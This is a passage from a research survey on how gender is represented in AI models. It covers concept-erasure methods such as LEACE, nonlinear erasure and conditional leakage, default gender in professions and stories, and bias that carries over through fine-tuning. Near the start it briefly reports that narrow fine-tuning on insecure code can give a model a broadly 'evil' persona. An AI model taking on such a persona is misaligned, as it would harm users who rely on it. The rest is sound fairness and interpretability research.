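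The philosopher Jonathan Birch has objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also reuses internal results from earlier tokens. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens). They regard these links as similar to the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time.

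But they argue that research on persona vectors makes two other views promising. Both tie the mind to a persona, either within a conversation (the instance-persona view) or at the level of the model (the model-persona view). Part of their evidence is that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. They explain that directions organise whole sets of dispositions, so a small change in training can select a different character.

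The Assistant Axis gives some support to both persona views. All three models have a recognisable default character that they keep in ordinary tasks, but a few emotional messages can move them away from it. Such a conversation has one subject whose personality changes if minds belong to virtual instances, but it may have two subjects if minds belong to personas.

Kocielnik and colleagues' results are a problem for the view that a persona vector is a personality trait. Beckmann and Butlin describe interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. By the same standard, a vector that makes a model call itself a risk-taker without changing how it plays doesn't give the model that trait, but only changes how it describes itself.

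## Can a trait be erased completely from a model's activations?

Completely erasing a trait means transforming the activations so that no classifier, including a neural network, can predict the trait from them. This is a stricter goal than changing a model's behaviour. Linear erasure only prevents linear classifiers from predicting the trait. The layers after an edit are nonlinear too, so the model could still use whatever information linear erasure leaves behind. Gonen and Goldberg recovered gender from corrected word embeddings with a nonlinear classifier, so their result doesn't show how much linear information was left.

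### Removing one probe after another

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the trait.
2. Remove the direction of its weights from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common group.

The repetition is necessary because removing even the best probe's direction usually leaves some distance between the groups' averages. In the earlier example, where the averages differ by (2, 1) and the variances within each group are 4 and 1, 60% of that distance remained. If the groups are equally large and both numbers follow bell curves, the first probe classifies 76% of activations correctly and the second still classifies 64% correctly.

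Each further round of INLP also deletes information unrelated to the trait. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, ran 20 rounds to remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a version of BERT. This deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2022, chooses the edit and the probe together. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor that tries to recover the trait and a linear transformation of limited rank that tries to prevent this. In symbols, R-LACE looks for the projection P that makes the best possible probe as bad as possible:

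max over P of [ min over probes of loss(probe, Px) ]

The limit on rank lets P remove only a few directions, often just one. R-LACE searches for P by gradual optimisation, so it may not find the best one. When Belrose and colleagues tested erasing gender from BERT, R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy close to chance with a small edit, but INLP did not.

### LEACE and equal averages

Belrose and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. They proved that no linear classifier can have a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. (The loss is the error measure that training minimises.)

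The proof relies on the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. For the usual loss functions, replacing every score in a group with the group's average score never increases the loss. If the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so no linear classifier beats a constant guess. If the averages differ, a classifier that puts a small weight on the difference does beat it.

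Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the trait, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a trait with two groups the formula simplifies to

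r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · Δ)] Δ,  w = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the mean difference and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of all the activations. The vector w points the same way as the best probe in the example above. LEACE thus measures the trait with the probe's direction but removes it along the mean difference.

In the example, w points along (0.5, 1) and w · Δ is 2. If the overall average is zero, an activation of (3, 0) has a score of 1.5. LEACE subtracts 1.5/2 = 0.75 times Δ, which leaves (1.5, −0.75). Ordinary neutralising along the mean difference also makes the group averages equal, but it subtracts 1.2 times Δ from this activation. The average squared change over all activations is 3.75 for LEACE and 4.65 for ordinary neutralising.

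*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a trait by steering is a special case of LEACE when activations average zero, have equal variances and are uncorrelated. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the midpoint edit from the hiring experiments usually leaves some distance between the groups' averages.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to gender in the last layer of BERT, using short biographies labelled with gender and occupation. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of an occupation classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in each occupation. The typical gap between these two rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the occupation classifier on the activations with gender erased, the gap rose again to 0.158, even though a linear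 classifier still could not predict gender better than chance.

After a single edit, later layers can also turn nonlinear information back into a linear signal. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. So language models rely heavily on linear information about grammar, but the test doesn't show whether the same is true of gender.

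### Roger's puzzle

In the online post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Fabien Roger tried to remove gender from the middle of a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, then removed the classifier's direction from the activations. He did the same with a single direction from R-LACE. He also tried flipping the activations along each direction, moving those on the female side to the male side and vice versa.

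The table shows how well a new classifier could predict gender after each removal, and how strongly the model still preferred "he" for men and "she" for women. The preference runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible), and a negative value means the model preferred the wrong pronoun.

| Direction edited | Classifier accuracy after removal | Pronoun preference after removal | Pronoun preference after reversal |
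|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.87 | – |
| Linear classifier | 90% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| R-LACE | about 50% | 0.73 | −0.29 |

Removing the R-LACE direction stopped the classifier from detecting gender, but the model kept more than four fifths of its pronoun preference. Most of this preference, which Roger calls a bias, reflects factual information about gender.

In the discussion under the post, Ravfogel replied that he and his colleagues had also been surprised, and that they had begun R-LACE as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. INLP isn't optimal for classification, because the direction that best predicts a trait is generally not the one whose removal hides it best. Roger came to a similar view after correcting an error in his analysis. The classifier's direction separates the groups cleanly but by a small distance, while the R-LACE direction captures a large difference.

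The classifier's direction and the R-LACE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the R-LACE direction was close to the difference between the averages, removing the classifier's direction would have left √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the distance between them. That would explain why a new classifier still did so well.

One commenter argued that many boundaries can separate the groups almost perfectly, so a few borderline sentences determine which one the classifier finds. Another suggested that gender has so many connotations that the model stores it redundantly. A third possibility was dropout, a training technique that encourages a network to store backup copies by switching off random parts of it. Roger found similar results in GPT-Neo-125M, which he thought had been trained without dropout, so dropout is probably not the cause.

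A poor choice of direction explains the 90% but not why the pronoun preference stayed at 0.73 when a linear classifier could no longer detect gender. The most likely reasons are redundant clues and nonlinear information, which later layers can still use. As in Cyberey and colleagues' experiment, the reversal is good evidence that the model uses the direction. But in a follow-up post about a larger model, GPT-J, Roger notes that repeated runs of R-LACE gave different results, so no single run identifies *the* gender direction.

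### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose some number is −1 for half of group A, +1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But the absolute value is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, so a nonlinear classifier can always tell the groups apart.

A simple cut-off does better than chance here. Assigning everyone above 0.5 to group A and everyone else to group B is right for half of A and all of B, or 75% overall if the groups are equally large. LEACE's guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy. Logistic regression trained to minimise the loss would give this number no weight, but someone could still choose a useful cut-off by hand.

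Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to close this gap by matching the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. They measured the difference between two distributions by comparing how similar activations are within each group and between groups:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

The similarity k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With σ = 1, the example above gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so MMD detects a difference that comparing the averages would miss.

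Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes MMD small. It assumes that all the information about the trait lies in a limited set of directions, and it deletes those directions completely. In the example, it would have to delete the number itself, along with anything else the network stored there. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and no choice is best for every purpose. A second version applies LEACE first, because a small MMD doesn't guarantee equal averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger report that LEOPARD erases gender and other attributes better than earlier nonlinear methods on many standard benchmarks.

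### What perfect erasure must cost

Perfect erasure is easy if nothing else matters, since replacing every activation with the same vector removes every trait. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much other information can survive. Write X for the original activation, A for the trait and Z for the edited activation. Perfect erasure means that Z carries no information about A, or I(Z; A) = 0. The paper proves that the information Z keeps about X then can't exceed the information in X once the trait is known:

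I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

Suppose a model has eight equally likely activations, four for women and four for men. Specifying one of the eight takes 3 bits, but only 2 if the gender is known, so perfect erasure can keep at most 2 bits. Erasure reaches this limit by merging the activations in four pairs, each made up of one activation for a woman and one for a man.

Every bit of information counts equally toward the limit, however useful it is. Suppose that three of the four women are nurses and the other is an engineer, while three of the four men are engineers and the other is a nurse. One pair can consist of two nurses and another of two engineers, but the other two pairs must each combine a female nurse with a male engineer. A classifier that could identify every occupation before the edit can be right at most 75% of the time after it. The edit kept the full 2 bits but still removed some information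 about occupation, because occupation was correlated with gender.

The proof assumes that the number of possible activations is finite and that no activation occurs for both women and men. The second assumption fails for texts that don't reveal the person's gender. The limit may also be unreachable for some data.

Finding such an edit can be harder than proving it exists. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide a trait from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the trait could be encrypted in the activations, and someone who can't decrypt it wouldn't know what to remove.

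### Nonlinear erasure in 13 language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tried to remove gender from the activations of 13 language models while preserving occupation, then tested how much gender information remained. The models had 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and the activations came from the middle layer as each model processed 12,000 biographies.

Their method trains a nonlinear classifier to predict gender and calculates how to change each activation to make the prediction less certain. To keep the edited activations realistic, it uses only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited activations differ from one another. Each step moves an activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The method repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the classifier every eight rounds.

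The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then removes two more directions along which one gender's activations vary more than the other's. The table shows how accurately a newly trained nonlinear classifier predicted gender at each stage, for five of the models and on average. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.9% of the time.

| Model | After LEACE | After also removing variance differences | After MANCE++ | Change in occupation accuracy, MANCE++ |
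|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.9% | 68.4% | 53.8% | −2.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.9% | 79.4% | 53.9% | −0.6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 85.1% | 81.5% | 53.9% | −2.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.8% | 56.2% | 53.9% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 60.6% | 53.9% | −1.0 points |
| Average of all 13 | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% | −1.4 points |

LEACE therefore left a lot of gender information in most models. MANCE++ seems to have removed it with a modest loss of occupation accuracy. It reduced the gender classifier to chance in 12 of the 13 models when occupation accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5 points, but in only three when the limit was 1 point. Without the restriction to realistic directions, the method left more gender information and reduced occupation accuracy more often.

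The results for Gemma-3-12B are a reason for caution. A classifier couldn't predict gender after LEACE, but after a further edit, gender could be predicted with 60.6% accuracy. An edit that uses only the activations can't add information about gender, so the first classifier must have missed some that was still there. It was a small network, trained only briefly. Avitan and colleagues also chose the round in which this test classifier came closest to chance, out of all those that preserved enough occupation accuracy. With 60 rounds to choose from, they may sometimes have picked one in which the classifier failed to learn. They note that they tested with only one fixed kind of classifier and that their results don't guarantee gender is unrecoverable.

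### Hidden overall but exposed within an occupation

A trait can be unpredictable across a whole population but easy to predict among people with the same job. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage.

Imagine a model that stores gender in the first number of its activations (1 for women, −1 for men) and occupation in the second (1 for nurses, −1 for engineers). Women and men are equally common, but 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are engineers. The last column shows He and colleagues' variant of LEACE, which removes differences between women and men within each occupation.

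| Person | Share of people | Original | After LEACE | After erasure within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0.6, 1) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Female engineer | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−0.6, −1) |
| Male engineer | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−0.6, −1) |

After LEACE, the women's average on the second number is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the men's average is also 0. A linear probe trained on everyone therefore can't detect gender. But among nurses, all the women are at 0.4 and all the men at 1.6, so a cut-off at 1 identifies every nurse's gender. A program that ranked applicants for a nursing job by this number would place every man above every woman.

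LEACE creates this difference because women are more often nurses, so making the overall averages equal requires lowering the occupation number for women and raising it for men. Erasing gender within each occupation instead leaves female and male nurses at the same point. A classifier can still predict gender correctly 80% of the time, but only by identifying the occupation.

He and colleagues proved that no edit can achieve both aims and still preserve a linear signal for occupation. If women and men in the same occupation have the same average activation, then in this example

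μ(women) − μ(men) = (0.8 − 0.2) × [μ(nurses) − μ(engineers)]

The left side is zero only if nurses and engineers also have the same average. The conflict disappears only when gender and occupation are uncorrelated.

Full erasure doesn't avoid the conflict either. If gender and occupation are correlated, and an edited activation is completely independent of gender but still informative about occupation, then anyone who knows the occupation can learn something more about gender from the activation. This can happen even without a correlation. Suppose a number is 1 for female nurses and male engineers and 0 for male nurses and female engineers, and all four groups are equally large. The number alone doesn't help to predict gender, but the number and the occupation together determine it.

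Conditional leakage probably also explains what happened when Belrose and colleagues retrained their occupation classifier. They measured the gap between women and men in the same occupation, but LEACE equalises only the averages for women and men across all occupations.

He and colleagues tested their theory on photographs of faces and on 19,237 chest X-rays, not on gender within occupations. For the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A tube was visible in 1,423 images, 1,253 of which also showed a collapsed lung. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the feature above a random image without it. Random guessing would score 50%.

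| What the classifier detects | Original | After LEACE | After erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all images | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Same, linear classifier only | 82.2% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

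The second row shows that the activations edited with LEACE still reveal more about tubes than the diagnosis does. An ordinary check would miss this, because tube detection after LEACE scores 80.4%, below the 88.6% that someone who knew only the diagnosis would score. Erasure within diagnoses hid the tube about as well as LEACE and did much less damage to the linear detection of collapsed lungs, but neither method stopped nonlinear classifiers from detecting the tube.

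The advantage over LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the attributes. Most of the 85 pairs of face attributes were only weakly correlated, and for those pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

### Was gender ever only a direction?

If gender only shifted activations along one direction, LEACE would remove it completely. Suppose that every activation has the form

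x = n + gΔ

where g is the person's gender and n is everything else, independent of gender. LEACE maps Δ to zero, so the result depends only on n, and no classifier of any kind could recover g. The average accuracy of 74.3% after LEACE therefore shows that, in most of the 13 models, the effect of gender on the activations is more than a shift along one direction.

A nonlinear classifier can recover gender after LEACE even if the model stores gender in a simple way. In the table of nurses and engineers, the imaginary model stores gender as a single number. After LEACE, the four kinds of people are still at four different points, so a nonlinear classifier can identify everyone's gender without being given their occupations. This is possible only because gender was correlated with occupation. Real biographies contain many more correlates of gender, such as hobbies, universities and writing style.

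Because a nonlinear classifier can recover gender after linear erasure, one direction can't hold all the information about it. The model may still have one main gender direction and store many correlated properties elsewhere. To separate gender from those properties, researchers could erase gender within each occupation and compare the remaining accuracy with that of a text-only baseline. They would also have to change the information the nonlinear classifier used and check whether the model's answers changed.

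## Is a model's default person already gendered?

Texts often mention a person without giving their gender, as in "the engineer called back". A model might use its default representation of such a person as a template, and represent a woman or a man by adding something female or male to it. But because English speakers have long used "man" for people in general, a model trained on their texts may have a template that is already close to its representation of a man, so that it adds something only to represent a woman.

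### Three points that people call neutral

Suppose that men average 4 on a model's gender direction, women average 1 and people of unstated gender average 3.2. Someone who wants to neutralise gender could then move every projection to any of three values:

| Target | Value | Shift for men | Shift for women | Shift for unstated gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3.2 |
| Midpoint of the groups | 2.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
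| Default representation | 3.2 | −0.8 | +2.2 | 0 |

All three values close the gap between women and men on this direction, but each makes the model represent people differently. Zero has no special connection with gender, and here it lies further towards the female end than the average woman. Zero was also not the balanced point between female and male in Cyberey and colleagues' experiment with Qwen-1.8B. The midpoint, which Karvonen and Marks used in their hiring experiments, is equally far from the two groups but doesn't take into account where the model places a person of unstated gender.

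The default of 3.2 lies 73% of the way from women to men. It may be an average weighted by the model's estimate of how many engineers are men, since an estimate of 73% would give 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1 ≈ 3.2. Or the model may treat men as the standard kind of person. For jobs that mostly women do, the default should move to the female side if it is a weighted average, but should still lean male for many of those jobs if men are the standard.

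### Unmarked professions in an image generator

In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) measured defaults in two versions of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture to fit a written prompt. They used activations from the network's middle layer. These activations normally change as the model removes the noise step by step, so the researchers added a component that lets the model predict the finished picture in one step, and recorded the activation at that step.

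They had ChatGPT write ten prompts for each of ten professions, such as "a doctor examining an X-ray", and made a male and a female version of each. If h₀, h_m and h_f are the activations for the unmarked, male and female versions, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), their measure is

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

A positive Δ means the unmarked profession is closer to its male version. Zeng and colleagues also generated pictures from the unmarked prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them as women or men. CLIP's labels were 96% accurate when checked against 1,800 hand-labelled pictures.

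| Profession | Δ, SD 1.5 | Pictures of women | Δ, SDXL | Pictures of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% | 0.0107 | 60% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% | 0.0172 | 33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% | 0.0185 | 3% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% | 0.0371 | 23% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% | 0.0428 | 7% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% | 0.0917 | 0% |

Nine of the ten unmarked professions were closer to the male version in SD 1.5, and all ten were in SDXL. Professions with a larger Δ generally produced fewer pictures of women, with a correlation across all ten, based on the published figures, of about −0.86 for SD 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. The ranking of professions changed little in SD 1.5 when the researchers replaced "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man", pronouns or first names.

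The measure is better at ranking professions than at finding the point of balance between genders. In SDXL, the unmarked teacher was closer to the male version, yet 60% of the pictures showed women. One reason may be that Δ compares whole activations, and adding "female" to a prompt can change more than gender. In a made-up example, the unmarked activation is (2.5, 0), the male one is (4, 0) and the female one is (1, 2), where the first number represents gender and the second represents style of dress. The unmarked activation is exactly midway between the other two on gender, but its straight-line distance is 1.5 to the male version and 2.5 to the female one. Zeng and colleagues accept that these other changes affect the result, and count them as part of what the model associates with each gender.

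The results can't distinguish hedging from a general male default, because teacher is the only one of the ten professions that people strongly associate with women. A few of the "neutral" prompts also contained gendered pronouns, including one about a lawyer "at his desk" and one about a scientist presenting "her research findings".

Even prompts without gendered words can suggest a gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans to rate how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. A researcher who averages activations over descriptions like these may be measuring the gender they suggest rather than the model's default.

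### People whose gender a picture hides

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, and included more jobs that mostly women do. The researchers generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people with their backs turned or with no visible face. A human checker discarded any picture with visible signs of gender, and the researchers showed the rest to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

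Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

| Occupation | Share of women in the US workforce | "Female" answers, range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7% | 12–42% |
| Scientist | 49% | 2–12% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42–67% |
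| Hairdresser | 92% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 3–28% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 60–88% |

If the models' answers matched the gender mix of the real workforce, they would not label nine out of ten hairdressers male. These answers are the best evidence for a male default, at least in models that have to infer gender from a picture. But the percentages may exaggerate how strongly the models lean, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will label every hairdresser male even if it assigns each only a 55% probability of being male. The pictures may also have contained cues that the checker missed, and even small cues affect the models. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal in one model's activations.

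To measure that signal, Marin-Llobet and colleagues mapped each image patch's activation into the model's word-vector space. For each patch, they took the 20 nearest of 42 gendered words, such as "mother" and "husband", and scored the balance between female and male ones. They then averaged the scores for the 5% of patches with the strongest lean. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, although the models' combined answers were mostly "male". The female lean shrank towards the last layer and sometimes reversed, whereas male leans persisted or grew.

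Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as late layers suppressing a female representation. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a version of one model without instruction training, so that training probably didn't create it. But the middle layers may associate the flower shop with women without representing the florist as a woman. The decline at the end also can't explain the answers, because these models compute their next word from the activation of the last text token, and nothing uses the activations of the picture patches after the last layer. The researchers say they have not located the suppression.

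Their intervention is more informative about neutralising gender. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they took the difference between the average vectors of female and male words as a gender direction, and set every picture patch's projection on that direction to zero at one middle layer. With 20 pictures per occupation, the share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 45% to 30% for pilots, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Removing the gender component made the answers more male. Similarly, when Limisiewicz and Mareček removed all the gender coordinates from ELECTRA, it defaulted to "he" for most women.

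Pushing the model toward "female" had a much larger effect. The researchers computed a second direction from pictures of visibly female and visibly male people, and added it to the middle layers. For three occupations that Qwen2-VL usually called male, "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding random directions of the same size changed them by only a few points. The researchers don't report a random control for the removal, so some of the drop for nurses could be general damage to the model. They don't claim to have corrected the bias, since a model that always answers "female" still has a gendered default.

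### What separates "woman" from "man" in a small model

*Micro-experiment*, an informal online post, looked for the same asymmetry in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. It compared how the model continues "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". The post used a tool that splits activations into features (patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing) and estimates how much each feature contributes to the next word.

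Among the features that contributed substantially, gender-related ones supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". Steering the female features at a strength of −0.1 was enough to change "woman" to "man", while steering the male features at −1.0 didn't produce a female word.

We would expect this if the default were at 3.2 in the earlier example. Removing what each name adds would move "John" from 4 to 3.2, which is still on the male side of the midpoint, and "Mary" from 1 to 3.2, which crosses the midpoint to the male side.

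But the experiment used only two prompts and one small model, and its author calls the measure only reasonable enough for an informal test. "Young man" may simply be a more common phrase than "young woman", which could lead the model to associate "young" with "man" even if it has no male default for people. Repeating the test with hundreds of names and several sentence patterns would help to rule this out. A quick check suggested a male default in German and French and a female one in Spanish, but commenters pointed out that the grammar of the German sentence revealed the gender. The author suspected the same problem in Spanish.

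A larger study of an older model also found a male lean. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, hid the words "person" and "people" in sentences from twentieth-century novels and had RoBERTa predict the hidden word. In general fiction, 52.4% of the predictions were neutral, 14.9% masculine and 7.5% feminine. For "the [person] who had invented brain sockets", the top prediction was "man", though the inventor in the novel is a woman. Some of the masculine predictions may use "man" to mean "person", as "a man of honor" can. The sentences also came from novels, so the result partly reflects whom novelists wrote about.

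### Defaults that depend on the task

Some models mostly invent women when asked to describe a fictional person, which would be unexpected if models simply had a male standard. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with six German prompts that asked for such a description without any stereotypes, and collected about 2,000 answers from each model. Four models mostly invented women: Claude 3 Haiku (93%), Llama 3.1 8B (71%), a European model (70%) and GPT-4o mini (64%). The other four invented women 28–38% of the time.

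German grammar explains part of this. The prompts used either the feminine noun "die Person" or the masculine noun "der Mensch" (the human being), both of which can refer to anyone. GPT-4o mini's characters matched the gender of the noun 80% of the time. If half of each model's prompts used each noun, GPT-4o mini would have made the character a woman about 94% of the time for "Person" and 34% for "Mensch". Claude's figures would be 96% and 90%, so grammar can't account for its preference for women. These models date from 2024. The study doesn't show whether the preference comes from ordinary text or from later training meant to counteract a male default.

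English stories about animals gave nearly the opposite result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a short passage in which an animal such as a bear or cat says that it must go somewhere. They sorted 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal, counting a story as neutral if it used "it" or "they" or only repeated the animal's name. They compared the results with 1,327 stories by readers of a data journalism site. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the neutral stories.

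| Writer | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

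On average, 57.2% of the models' stories were gender-neutral, 40.6% had a masculine animal and 2.2% had a feminine one. Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutral language can make bias worse by removing the few female characters. People were only given a river setting, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, the models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did, but about four fifths fewer feminine ones.

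However, neutral wording doesn't fully explain this. OLMo 3 used it most, but when it did gender an animal, its balance of genders was still nearly the same as people's. GPT-5.1 used it least and hardly ever wrote "she". How often a model mentions gender and which gender it uses are separate tendencies, and a correction can change one without the other.

The neutral animals are also weak evidence about gender-neutral people. The stories called almost all of these animals "it" or "the pig", and only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

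One Claude model invented women 93% of the time in German, while a later one wrote about feminine animals in under 4% of its English stories. The models, languages and tasks all differ, so nobody can attribute the difference to any one of them. Still, it makes a single default person for all purposes unlikely, even within one family of models, so it is safer to speak of a model's default for a particular kind of prompt.

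### What neutralising would do to the default

Whether an edit leaves the model balanced depends on how later layers respond to the target value. Suppose that in the earlier example they choose pronouns according to

log [P(he) / P(she)] = 2 × (projection − 2)

The model is balanced at a projection of 2, which is none of the three neutral points. If only "he" and "she" are possible, the targets have these effects:

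| Everyone's projection | Probability of "he" |
|---|---|
| Zero (0) | 2% |
| Midpoint (2.5) | 73% |
| Default (3.2) | 92% |

All three edits make the model treat women and men identically but leave it with a strong bias toward one pronoun. The last two would also make it use "he" for most mothers.

Common measures of an edit's success can miss a gendered default. Limisiewicz and colleagues' equation for the preference between "he" and "she" contains a constant b, which is the preference that remains for a word with no stereotypical or factual gender. An edit can remove the effect of stereotypes without changing b. The polarisation score that Bouchouchi and colleagues used can also miss the default. It would be zero for a model that made 90% of nurses and 90% of mechanics male.

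Neutralising also can't remove a default that doesn't lie along the direction. The model may still write "he" more often because of the last layer's word vectors, or because of cues, such as a hard hat, that it stores elsewhere. Neutralising probably won't make the model write "they" either.

A developer who wants to change the default could adjust the projection until sentences about people of unstated gender give "he" and "she" equally often. The edit should apply only to those people, so that mothers remain women, which requires a reliable way to tell when a text has left gender open. Even this wouldn't fix the stories if the model always picked its most likely word, because a 51% preference for "he" would still produce a male character every time. For fiction, choosing the female or the male average at random for each new character would make more sense. This is close to Finkley and colleagues'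 proposal that models should spread genders more evenly across characters instead of avoiding gender.

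## Does a model built on a biased one keep the bias after it is corrected?

The other kind of template is a starting model, which developers use to make a new one. The new model can inherit gender associations if developers copy the old model's weights and train them further on new data (fine-tuning), reuse only its word embeddings as input to a new system, or train a separate model on the old model's outputs.

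To stop a new model from inheriting bias, developers can correct either the starting model or the new training data. Most of the evidence suggests that the new data matter more, at least when they contain enough examples involving the trait. The advantage of correcting the starting model is that one correction would serve every system built on it.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias alone

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier. Suppose a starting model judges whether a face is old from two numbers, one for wrinkles and one for gender (1 for men, 0 for women), and gives each a weight of 1. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights w by a multiple of

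(σ(w · x) − y) x

where x is the input, y is the correct answer (1 for old, 0 for young) and σ turns the score into a probability. If all the new photographs show women, the second number in x is always 0, so the second weight never changes. The classifier may become excellent at judging women's ages, but it will still add a point to every man's score.

More generally, fine-tuning can't change how a linear classifier responds to a direction perpendicular to all the new examples. At least one such direction exists if there are fewer new examples than numbers in each input.

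Deep networks are more flexible, so Salman and colleagues tested them too. They added a yellow square to some of the dogs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained an image model on the result. They then adapted the model to other tasks, using photographs without squares. When they retrained only the last layer, adding a square to a test image still caused more mistakes than it did in models first trained without squares. Training all the layers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. They also tried correcting the new data by adding squares at random to images from every class. This removed the effect when they trained every layer, but not when they trained only the last one.

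They also trained models to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which 80% of the young people were women and 80% of the old people were men. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 photographs of women, half of them old and half young. The models were still more likely to call men old and women young, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. Adding men to the new photographs didn't fully solve this. Even with equal numbers of old and young men and women, models first trained on the biased data relied on gender more than models first trained on balanced data did.

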